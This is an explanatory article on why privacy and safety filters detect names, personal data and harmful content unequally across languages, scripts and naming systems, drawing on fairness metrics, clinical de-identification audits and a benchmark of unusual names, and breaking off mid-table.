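# Unequal protection from privacy and safety filters across languages, scripts and naming cultures

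## How privacy and safety filters work and what equal protection means

Companies that run AI services use automatic privacy and safety filters. Privacy filters find personal data, often called personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name, address, phone number or account number, so that the company can remove it. Safety filters look for harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon, so that the company can block it or pass it to a reviewer. Both are classifiers, which are programs that assign text, or parts of it, to categories.

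Privacy and safety filters make more mistakes in some languages and writing systems than in others, and with some kinds of names. When a privacy filter misses someone's name, that name stays in the data after other people's names have been removed. Someone who writes in a language that a safety filter handles badly may get less protection from abuse or have harmless messages blocked. How large the gap looks depends a good deal on how the errors are counted.

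### Where the filters sit

The earliest filter runs before the AI model exists. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, and people's names and contact details are scattered all through it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says on its consumer privacy page that it works to remove personal identifiers from its training sets where it can. In April 2026 it released a tool for this sort of work, Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's announcement of the tool suggests using it in training, indexing, logging and review, and mentions that the company runs a fine-tuned version itself. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted dataset.)

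Logs need the same treatment, because conversations with an assistant leave records that engineers read when something breaks and that may become training data for a later model. OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter (2026) recommends cleaning text before storing or indexing it, and redacting support transcripts and application logs. Removing or replacing the personal data in a text before sharing it is called de-identification. A name missed at this stage tends to spread, since every later copy of the log contains it.

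Safety filters check the user's prompt and the model's answer separately during a live conversation. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation service describes separate results for input and output. The model generates its answer as usual, and the application must then decide what to do with the results. If the application streams the answer piece by piece, the scores arrive only when the whole text is complete, so a user may read a harmful answer before it has been scored.

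### Three kinds of detector

OpenAI illustrates Privacy Filter with the text "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." A detector has to mark three exact stretches of text, called spans: the name, the address and the phone number.

The oldest method uses rules and word lists. A programmer writes one pattern for phone numbers, such as three digits, three digits and four digits separated by spaces, and another for a house number followed by something ending in "St." or "Road". To find names, the program checks each word against a list of first names, matches "Ben", and includes the capitalised word that follows, "Morgan". These rules find all three items quickly, and anyone can check why each one matched. But the phone pattern fails on French numbers, which are written in pairs of digits, unless someone has added a French pattern. A name list compiled from American records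 will probably lack Zaiton, a Malay woman's name that can stand alone. Rules work well for narrow formats but miss subtler personal information and handle context badly, as OpenAI pointed out in the announcement promoting its alternative.

A trained tagger learns from examples instead. People (or, increasingly, other models) mark the names, places and other details in many sentences, and the tagger learns to predict the marks. This task is called named entity recognition, or NER. Given the sentence about Ben Morgan, the tagger labels "Ben" as the beginning of a person's name, "Morgan" as its end, and "lives" as nothing it needs to mark. It also uses the surrounding words. Something that "lives at" an address and is referred to as "him" is very likely a person, so a tagger can mark a name that appeared nowhere in its training data. Privacy Filter is a tagger of this kind. It labels all the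 words in one pass and replaces each marked span with a placeholder. But contextual clues depend on the language, so a tagger that has learnt which words usually appear next to a name in English has learnt much less about which ones do in Hausa.

Finally, a developer can give the sentence to a general-purpose language model with a written instruction to list every piece of personal data and its type. This is called zero-shot use because the model is given no training examples from the task. The model writes back something like "Ben Morgan, name; 12 3rd St., address; 123 456 7890, phone number". The program must then find where each string occurs in the sentence. In *REDACT*, a comparison of detectors from all these families, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) searched the original for each string the model returned, and any string they could not find went unmatched. A redaction program that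 works this way will therefore leave an unusual name in the text if the model "corrects" its spelling in the reply. Large models are also slower and more expensive per sentence, and using one often means sending text to another company's server with the personal data still in it. OpenAI made Privacy Filter small enough for a laptop partly for this reason.

Products mix the methods. Microsoft's Presidio, one of the detectors in that comparison, combines written patterns with a trained tagger.

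### Guard models, thresholds and refusals

AI assistants filter harmful content mainly with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. The model receives a written policy with numbered categories of forbidden content, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, with only a small change in the wording of the instruction between the two.

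Llama Guard computes a probability for the first word of its output, and developers can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Developers who want their own policy choose a threshold and act on everything that scores above it. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than block content automatically, and warns that thresholds may need resetting when it upgrades the underlying model.

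The same threshold can work very differently in two languages. Suppose an English threat scores 0.80 and its faithful Hausa translation scores 0.45, because the model was trained on less Hausa. A threshold of 0.50 blocks the English threat but lets the Hausa one through. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 blocks both but causes more false alarms in every language.

In a refusal, the assistant itself declines a harmful request. It learns to do this in training, and no second program is involved. OpenAI, in a document on its privacy practices, says that it fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information about people. A guard model may pass a harmful prompt that the assistant then refuses, or block a harmless one that the assistant would have answered. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, therefore trained their guard model to label harmful prompts, harmful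 responses and refusals separately. However, OpenAI's guide points out that a refusal can itself set off the filter if it discusses the harmful subject.

A guard model's miss rate in a language may therefore be higher than the rate at which harm reaches people who use that language, since the assistant may refuse much of what the guard misses. But Kumar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which multilingual models produced harmful content more readily when prompted in languages other than English, so the guard and the assistant may well be weak in the same languages.

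### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of items the filter should catch that it does catch, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, here 90 out of 135, or 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The same 45 mistakes make up only 5% of harmless items but a third of all flags, because harmless items are much more common than items the filter should catch.

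F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.77. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter can't get a good F1 by flagging everything.

For a privacy filter, the same formulas apply to spans or words of personal data, but the score depends on how partial detections are counted. If a detector marks "Morgan" but leaves "Ben", exact matching counts the name as missed. Partial matching, which Vats and colleagues use as their main measure, gives full credit for any overlap, provided the type is right. They reason that two detectors may draw a boundary differently while both recognising the name. This is fair for comparing detectors but lenient as a measure of privacy, since half a name can be enough to identify someone.

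Developers can usually raise a filter's recall by accepting lower precision. Privacy Filter has settings that make it redact more broadly or more narrowly, and the model card warns that both kinds of error are harmful in medical or legal work, because a missed span exposes someone's private information and too much redaction removes context that a reviewer needs.

All these figures can be averages over very different groups of people. Take a service where 90% of the items that the filter should catch are in one language and 10% are in another, with recall of 0.97 in the larger language and 0.77 in the smaller:

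0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.77 = 0.95

The service can truthfully report recall of 0.95. Yet the filter misses 3% of items in the larger language and 23% in the smaller one, nearly eight times the rate, and the smaller language accounts for 46% of all misses. The smaller a group is, the less its misses lower overall recall. If a language supplied only 1% of the items and the filter missed every one of them, while still missing 3% of the rest, overall recall would be 0.96. Averaging the two languages with equal weight gives 0.87, which suggests a problem but doesn't show which language has it.

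OpenAI reports in its developer notes that the omni-moderation model is more accurate across forty languages than the previous model. That is good news for speakers of those languages, but it only compares a new model with an old one, and the gap between English and another language could still have grown.

Some researchers try to avoid depending on a choice of threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, reports precision, recall and F1 for each group that hateful posts target. It also reports the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is useful for judging how well a model separates the two, but it would not detect the Hausa problem above. If every Hausa score, for harmful and harmless messages alike, were 0.35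 below its English counterpart, the messages would rank in the same order in both languages and the two areas would be equal, but a shared threshold would still let far more Hausa threats through.

### What equal protection could mean

Equal protection could mean equal recall, so that a harmful message or a personal name has the same chance of being caught in every language. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this equal opportunity, and they use the term equalized odds for the stricter requirement that false positive rates also be equal. They had decisions such as loans in mind, where equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, but the idea applies quite directly to filters. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, describe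 moderation as a good for the people whom abuse targets, so unequal miss rates may be a matter of distributive justice.

Equal false positive rates protect a different group, people who want to keep writing harmless things. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every language, which matters to a moderator who has to act on it.

One would like to have all of these. An imperfect filter generally can't provide them when harmful content is more common in one group than in the other. Call the language in the table above language A, where 100 messages in 1,000 are harmful, and suppose that in language B the figure is 200 in 1,000. Here are the ways to match A on two measures at a time:

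| | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.67 |
| B, matching recall and false positive rate | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.82 |
| B, matching recall and precision | 180 of 200 | 90 of 800 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.67 |
| B, matching false positive rate and precision | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.67 |

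Matching recall and the false positive rate between A and B seems the least harmful option, but a third of flags are then wrong in A and less than a fifth in B. If recall and precision match instead, the filter flags harmless messages in B more than twice as often as in A. If precision and the false positive rate match, the filter misses 120 of the 200 harmful messages in B.

The figures follow from an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out, where p is the share of items that are truly positive (here, harmful):

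false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If the base rate p differs between two groups while precision and recall are the same, the false positive rate must also differ. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled high-risk. The company that made the score replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with those rates no imperfect score with equal precision could also have equal error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves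 a closely related theorem for scores in general, which states that three natural fairness conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The impossibility result perhaps matters less in practice than its name suggests. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that exact equality is rarely needed, and that many models are roughly fair on all three measures if small differences are tolerated, even when base rates differ moderately. The example fits this claim. A filter that catches 172 of the harmful messages in language B and flags 68 of the harmless ones has recall of 0.86, a false positive rate of 8.5% and precision of 0.72, each within five percentage points of language A. But a tolerance set in percentage points is most lenient for small rates. A rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 8.5% is within the tolerance,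 yet it means 70% more false alarms for people who did nothing wrong.

The theorem also doesn't justify a gap like the one between 0.97 and 0.77, because it doesn't rule out equal recall. Hardt and colleagues show how to get equal recall from an existing score without retraining the model, by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the Hausa example, the service would flag at 0.40 in Hausa and at 0.50 in English. The service needs labelled examples from each language to choose the thresholds, and these are scarce for low-resource languages. It must also identify each message's language. If the scores are less informative in Hausa, and not just lower, equal recall will mean more false alarms for Hausa speakers. Requiring equal false positive rates as well would then limit both languages to the filter's performance in Hausa, so English speakers would lose protection and Hausa speakers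 would gain no more. Improving the filter for Hausa speakers would then require a better model.

Equal recall seems the natural first requirement for privacy filters, since the person whose name stays in the text bears the harm and usually never learns of it. The choice is harder for safety filters, because the people endangered by missed threats and the people silenced by false flags often speak the same language and are sometimes the same people.

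### Scripts, mixed languages and names

Names are easy to find in English largely because they begin with a capital letter and have spaces around them. Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and Chinese have no capital letters, so a detector that relies on capitals loses its best clue. Chinese and Japanese also don't put spaces between words, so the detector has to work out where a name like 毛泽东 (Mao Ze Dong) begins and ends before it can mark it. Capitals are irregular even in Latin script. *Personal names around the world*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, gives McNamara and van der Waals as examples, and people typing to a chatbot often skip capitals entirely.

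Transliteration, which means writing a word from one script in another, can give one name several spellings. Muhammad, Mohammed and Mohamed are all common ways to write one Arabic name in Latin letters, and a word list with only one of them misses the rest. Japanese names can be ambiguous in both scripts. According to W3C, readers may pronounce the family name 東海林 as either Tōkairin or Shōji, and at least three other family names, written with different characters, also become Shōji in Latin letters. A program that has redacted 東海林 in one paragraph therefore cannot easily determine whether "Shoji" in the next refers to the same person.

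Many people also mix languages within a sentence or conversation, which is called code-mixing. For example, "Kal Priya ko call karna" ("call Priya tomorrow") is Hindi written in Latin letters with an English verb. An English tagger has little useful context around the name, and a Hindi tagger trained on Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, may not recognise Hindi in Latin letters. A service that sets thresholds by language must first assign the sentence to one.

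A naming system is a culture's rules for how many parts a name has, what order they come in and what they mean. W3C's guide for people who design web forms warns against assuming that everybody has a first name followed by a family name. That assumption is just as easy to build into a detector or its training data. Some people have names one letter long, and many people in southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only a given name. A rule that looks for two capitalised words in a row will miss those single names.

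In some cultures, the second part of a name is a patronymic, which is formed from the father's name. The Malay name Isa bin Osman means "Isa, son of Osman", and a man with this name is addressed as Mr. Isa. Iceland's Björk Guðmundsdóttir is the daughter of Guðmundur Gunnarsson, so a program that links relatives by surname would not connect them. Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hungarian and Vietnamese names put the family name first, but the polite form of address in Vietnamese uses the given name. Nguyễn Tấn Dũng is Mr. Dũng, so a detector that finds his full name once and then searches for "Nguyễn" will leave every later mention of "Mr. Dũng" in place.

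Long names create another problem because a detector may catch only part of them. María José Carreño Quiñones has two family names, one from each parent, and Brazilians may have three or four. If a detector marks only "María José Carreño", partial matching counts this as a success even though her mother's family name stays in the document. The guide's Arabic example, Abu Karim Muhammad al-Jamil ibn Nidal ibn Abdulaziz al-Filistini, contains the names of the man's son, father and grandfather, so missing part of it could expose a relative as well.

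That name also contains ordinary words: al-Jamil means "the beautiful" and al-Filistini means "the Palestinian". In Madurai Mani Iyer, a name from southern India, the first part is a town and the last a caste, and a detector may well label Madurai as a place rather than as part of a name. English names such as Grace, Hope and Will are also ordinary words, but a capital letter in mid-sentence often marks them as names. Detectors can also mistake ordinary words for names. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on machine-generated sentences that spelt out personal data, such as an email address, in the radio alphabet, its precision fell because words like "charlie" and "oscar" resembled names.

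## Patient names in American clinical notes

Medical researchers want to study hospital records, but people's names appear throughout them. An American hospital may share these records after removing the details that identify people, and it often uses software for much of that work. Several research teams have tested whose names the software misses.

### The Safe Harbor rule

The Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It gives them two ways to de-identify a record. Under Expert Determination, a specialist must conclude, and document, that the risk of someone identifying a patient is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers and any date more exact than a year, and it must not know of anything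 left in the record that would identify the patient.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) administers the rule. According to HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, as it stood in April 2026, Safe Harbor requires the removal of the names of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members, but not the names of doctors. Patients' initials must also be removed. This applies to a doctor's typed narrative as well as the labelled boxes on a form, if the item is "recognizable as an identifier". Alder (2026) reports in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026 to support care coordination and strengthen people's rights to their own health information.

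Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove every patient's name, with no permitted error rate, so a hospital whose tool catches 95% of names still has to remove the rest. A missed name matters more because the Privacy Rule stops applying to a record after de-identification. A hospital that wrongly believes it has removed every name could share a diagnosis with the patient's name still next to it, and Safe Harbor doesn't require the recipient to sign anything.

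### Earlier audits

Some of the first evidence came from outside medicine. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) put 123 first names into sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash" and counted how often general-purpose taggers recognised each one as a person. The names were sorted by gender and by four labels: Black, White, Hispanic and Muslim. Every tagger but one recognised White names most often. The larger English model of spaCy, a widely used free library for processing language, recognised 96% of White women's names and 78% of Black men's. The exception built its representation of each word from the letters, which helps with names that were not in the training data.

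About fifteen names per group is not many. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) inserted more than 4,000 names into 32 customer-service chat messages and tested redaction products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Presidio). Google's service missed 51.2% of the given names most associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people, but only 18.6% of White names that were about as common in the American population, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. Many of the Asian names missed most often had only two letters, such as My, In and Do, but Asian names were also almost always missed more often than White names of the same length.

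Full names were much easier to detect. When Mansfield and colleagues used the names of members of Congress, Google's service missed only 7.3% overall, but the rate was 12.1% for Asian and Pacific Islander members and 6.7% for White members. Discharge summaries usually give full names, but they also run to several pages and contain many drug names, so results from chat messages are a poor predictor of how well the tools would work in a hospital.

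### Nine tools and 16,000 notes

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) ran the test on real hospital text. The researchers made 100 templates from discharge records of Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts, by marking every name and replacing the other identifiers with invented ones. The average template was nearly 13,000 characters long and mentioned three or four people about twice each.

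They then compiled 16 sets of names that varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. Each set had 20 first names and 20 last names, which combine into 400 full names. They took popularity from Social Security and census records, and the link between first names and race from mortgage applications, on which people state their own race. The most popular American names were all mainly White, so to compare races fairly, the researchers used names of middling popularity, with first names ranked between 400th and 8,000th in the 2000s. The White sets included Wade and Mabel, the Black sets Cedric and Aisha, the Asian sets Rajeev and Priya, and the Hispanic sets Leonel and Luisa. The researchers filled each template ten times from each set, which made 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

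Xiao and colleagues ran nine tools on these notes: three general language libraries (spaCy, Stanza and flair), three commercial services (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and three free programs for medical records (NeuroNER, Philter and MIST). Google's medical services did not accept free text, so its results come from its general redaction service rather than a medical one.

Their measure of inequality is the recall equality difference. It is the average distance between each group's recall and the recall for all the groups together:

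recall equality difference = (1 / number of groups) × sum of |group's recall − overall recall|

Suppose a tool has recall of 0.98 for White names, 0.96 for Hispanic names, 0.94 for Black names and 0.84 for Asian names, with the same number of names in each group. Overall recall is 0.93. The groups lie 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.09 away from it, so the result is:

(0.05 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.045

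This tool misses 2% of White names and 16% of Asian names. Asian names account for 57% of the misses, though they make up a quarter of the names.

The example is close to a real case, because 0.045 was NeuroNER's score for race. Here are the results for all nine tools, with the race gap in the fourth column and the distance of the most distant group from the average in the fifth:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Race gap | Most distant group |
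|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Microsoft | 0.664 | 0.960 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| NeuroNER | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Amazon | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Stanza | 0.678 | 0.881 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Google | 0.609 | 0.869 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Philter | 0.227 | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MIST | 0.474 | 0.751 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| spaCy | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

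NeuroNER had the highest precision of the nine and the third-highest recall, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might well choose it. But its recall differed from its average by a mean of 0.045 across the four groups, and by 0.089 for one of them. Because the groups are of equal size, the distances above the average must equal the distances below it, at 0.09 each. Almost all of the distance below the average therefore came from one group, Asian names, for which the researchers describe NeuroNER's recall as very low. Its recall for these names must have been about 12 percentage points below its average for the other three groups.

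The three commercial services all did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. Flair had the best recall and the smallest race gap apart from Philter's, so greater accuracy doesn't have to come with less equality. Flair's gap of 0.006 was statistically significant, but with this many names even a trivial difference will be.

Popularity also affected recall, but averaged over the nine tools, recall was still higher for the rarest White names than for Asian names of middling popularity. The rarest names included first names given to only five American babies in the whole of the 2000s. A plausible explanation, though only my guess, is that Leslee, one of the rare names, resembles names that are common in English training text, while Xin does not.

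The Asian name sets mix Chinese, Vietnamese and South Asian names and pair first and last names at random, so a note could contain a name like Rajeev Ngo. Such combinations may be harder for a tagger than the names of real patients. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller than the measured one. On the other hand, the test uses only given names followed by family names, so it leaves out the single names and patronymics that other naming systems use.

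### What equality is worth at low precision

Philter, a rule-based tool, had nearly the same recall for every racial group and for both genders, which made it the fairest tool in the study by the recall equality difference. But it missed a fifth of all names, and 77% of what it flagged was not a name. In an average note, with about seven mentions of names, it would flag about 25 items, fewer than six of them names, and would miss one or two mentions.

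Flair missed roughly 4% of names in the racial group furthest from its average, while Philter missed about 21% in every group, so every group was safer with flair. Even NeuroNER, which had the largest race gap, probably caught more Asian names than Philter did. The race gap doesn't reflect these differences between tools because it only compares groups with one another. On the 20 hardest templates, Philter's recall fell to 0.562, but its race gap was still 0.000.

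A hospital can use the gap between groups to see which patients bear the remaining risk. If only a few names survive in a shared dataset and most of them belong to Asian patients, those patients bear most of the risk of exposure. The gap is therefore useful for choosing between tools with similar recall. It is a very weak reason to prefer Philter, particularly since the 20 or so wrong deletions in each note could include the drug names and diagnoses that researchers wanted the notes for.

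### Names that are also English words

Xiao and colleagues found that many of the names the tools missed most often had another meaning in English. An Dizon and An Son were the two most often missed, and Cleveland Spikes was fifth. Clinical notes often contain little context to help a tagger tell whether "An" is a name or an article. Two of the templates on which the tools did worst had long blocks of medication history with names scattered among the drugs.

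Names that double as English words are harder to find, whatever the person's race. Most of the race gap must have another cause, even if Asian and Black names double as words more often. The researchers tested five such first names for each of three groups, including Faith and Cliff for White people, Prince and Ivory for Black people, and Long and Young for Asian people. (They couldn't find enough Hispanic names of this kind.) Recall was poor in all three groups, but the differences between them remained, and their order was roughly the same as before for every tool except Stanza.

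Five names per group is weak evidence for this, and the words aren't equally common. "Long" appears in ordinary English far more often than "ivory". But Mansfield and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. The three tools in their study missed 42% of given names with another meaning and 24% of the rest, and the difference was larger for Black names. They classed Joy as an Asian name and Blessing as a Black one, and although the words are similar, the miss rate for Joy was 60% lower.

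Context can also mislead a tagger. Most of the nine tools did better when a name matched the gender implied by words in the note such as "Mr." or "daughter". Xiao and colleagues point out that names and these words may not match in the records of transgender and non-binary patients, who could therefore face a higher risk that comparisons by race would not reveal.

### Training on more varied names

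The remedy that Xiao and colleagues tried was fine-tuning. They took 1,000 training texts, either clinical narratives or Wikipedia articles, and filled them with 160 names. In one version the names were diverse, with ten from each of the 16 sets. In the other they were simply the most popular American names that did not appear in any of the sets. The test used the original hospital templates and only names that the model had not met in training. These are the results for spaCy:

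| Training text and names | Recall | Race gap | Popularity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.623 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Clinical text, diverse names | 0.950 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Clinical text, popular names | 0.737 | 0.094 | 0.127 |
| Wikipedia, diverse names | 0.830 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| Wikipedia, popular names | 0.492 | 0.059 | 0.326 |

Clinical text with diverse names raised recall from 0.623 to 0.950. The same text with popular names raised it only to 0.737, made the popularity gap five times as large and more than tripled the race gap. A developer who checked only overall recall would have counted this as an improvement. NeuroNER started with a recall of 0.953. Popular names lowered it to 0.865, while diverse names raised it to 0.978 and cut the race gap from 0.044 to 0.019.

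The researchers conclude that their recipe reduces unfairness in both tools, especially by race and popularity. For spaCy and race the evidence is weak, since the average deviation fell only from 0.027 to 0.024, which is within the margin of error. The deviation also grew relative to the share of names missed. Before fine-tuning, spaCy missed 38% of names, so a deviation of 0.027 was small by comparison. It now misses 5%, and 0.024 is about half of that. Patients in every group are probably much better off, but the names still missed may be spread less evenly across groups than before.

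A larger model might avoid the problem. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-4, given a one-line instruction to list the names in each note, had precision and recall of 0.980 and a race gap of 0.001, and that names with other meanings caused few errors. Small differences by gender and decade remained. To use it, a hospital would have to send its unredacted notes to another company.

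### Identifiers from five other languages

In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) compared small and large models that a hospital can run on its own machines. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital records in which masks replace the real identifiers, and filled in realistic false ones generated by the program Faker. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on 1,000 notes with American identifiers. On other notes with American identifiers, it had precision and recall of 0.99.

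The researchers then kept the notes in English but took the identifiers from Faker's settings for Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali. BERT's recall dropped to between 0.75 and 0.83. Its precision stayed at 0.99, so a reviewer who checked only the redactions would not have noticed the missed identifiers. With British, Australian and Canadian identifiers, recall was at least 0.97.

The swap covered addresses, phone numbers, hospitals and other identifiers as well as names, so the drop in recall isn't a measure of name recognition. Zambare and colleagues also scored names separately, for women and men, and the picture changes a good deal:

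| Identifiers | BERT, all identifiers | BERT, names only (women / men) | Llama-70B, all identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Bengali | 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.96 |

Overall recall was the same for Mandarin and Hindi identifiers, but BERT found about nine in ten Mandarin names and only about six in ten Hindi names. It missed nearly half of Bengali names. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on clinical notes, found at least 93% of Hindi and Bengali names after the same fine-tuning. The two models were equally good on American identifiers, so a hospital could not have predicted the difference from a standard test.

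Llama-70B, a model from Meta several hundred times larger than BERT, kept its recall between 0.95 and 0.97 with written instructions and no fine-tuning, but its precision was between 0.62 and 0.81. Its precision was only 0.75 even on American identifiers, so the unfamiliar ones were not the main cause. It is unclear how much the extra deletions matter. An automated check found that nearly all sentences in the American notes kept their clinical meaning, but Llama-70B itself did the checking. Its slowness is a clearer drawback, since it needed more than three and a half hours for 100 notes and BERT needed 67 seconds.

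Varied training solved most of the problem for the small models. After fine-tuning on identifiers from all the languages and English-speaking countries in the study, BERT's recall was at least 0.995 for each of them. Some of this could be memorization, since Faker draws on fixed lists, some of them short, and the same names may have appeared in both training and test data. A stricter version of the experiment excluded the tested language from training. BERT's recall was still 0.993 on Mandarin identifiers and 0.981 on Spanish ones. ClinicalBERT's recall on Mandarin was lower, at 0.951, so it missed about 5% of identifiers, compared with 0.2% when training included Mandarin.

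A hospital can therefore narrow the gap cheaply by fine-tuning a small model on a wider range of invented identifiers. It could also withhold the records of patients whose names its tool handles badly, but Xiao and colleagues reject that option because medical models trained on the remaining records would work less well for the patients left out. Fine-tuning requires suitable identifiers, which are easier to obtain in some languages than in others. Zambare and colleagues meant to cover the most widely spoken languages but dropped Arabic from the full evaluation because Faker had no well-defined Arabic identifiers for some categories.

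## Unusual names read by large language models, and Anthropic's Clio

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested language models on very short texts containing real names that look like the names of other things. This was a harder test than Xiao and colleagues' hospital notes, on which GPT-4 did so well that a developer might expect large language models to eliminate unequal name detection. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues also tried the names on Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study what people do with its AI assistant, Claude.

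### Name regularity bias

Pham and colleagues imagine a company that uses a language model to summarise a meeting and remove the employees' names before other staff read the summary. The model removes Williams but leaves in Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, because it mistakes the name for the country Albania. They attribute errors of this kind to name regularity bias, a model's tendency to interpret a name from its spelling rather than its context. Earlier researchers had described the bias in BERT, the small language model that Zambare and colleagues fine-tuned.

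In another of their examples, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and adds that the culprit was probably there for a few days. Popular language models, including OpenAI's, labelled Adomite as a substance. No such substance exists, but Adomite is a recorded surname. The phrase "traces of" usually comes before a substance, many mineral names end in "-ite", and adamite is a real mineral. The word "culprit" suggests a person, though it could also refer to a chemical.

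Albanir and Adomite have no second meaning, unlike the names in clinical notes that are also English words, so a program with a complete list of the world's names could recognise them without any context.

### How AmBench works

To measure the bias, Pham and colleagues built a test called AmBench. They collected several million names from genealogy websites, Wikidata and other public lists, and kept those that become the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium when a single letter is added, removed or replaced. They then discarded every name that Wikidata also lists for something other than a person. About 12,000 names remained, including Canad, Kenye, Versache, Rewters and Bosite.

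The syndrome group is the largest, and unlike the other groups, its names have two parts. One example is Erlers Danlos, which is one letter away from Ehlers-Danlos syndrome. The researchers constructed these pairs from the names of syndromes, so the parts are real names, but there may be nobody called Erlers Danlos.

GPT-4o wrote two-sentence texts, and two people checked that each made sense with both a person's name and the name of a thing. The researchers chose five texts for each type of name. One for minerals begins "I am currently searching for", followed by the name, and continues "Some say the subject holds secrets waiting to be uncovered." The texts for places refer to the name as "she", and those for organisations mention "the manager". For comparison, the researchers used the past century's 100 most popular American names for boys and 100 most popular for girls.

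The language models worked zero-shot from a written instruction. Here is the recall for six of the twelve, with Flair, the tagger that did best on the hospital notes, and PrivateAI, a commercial product:

| Detector | Place | Organisation | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | Weighted average | Popular US names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
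| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.865 |
| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.965 |
| PrivateAI | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.995 |

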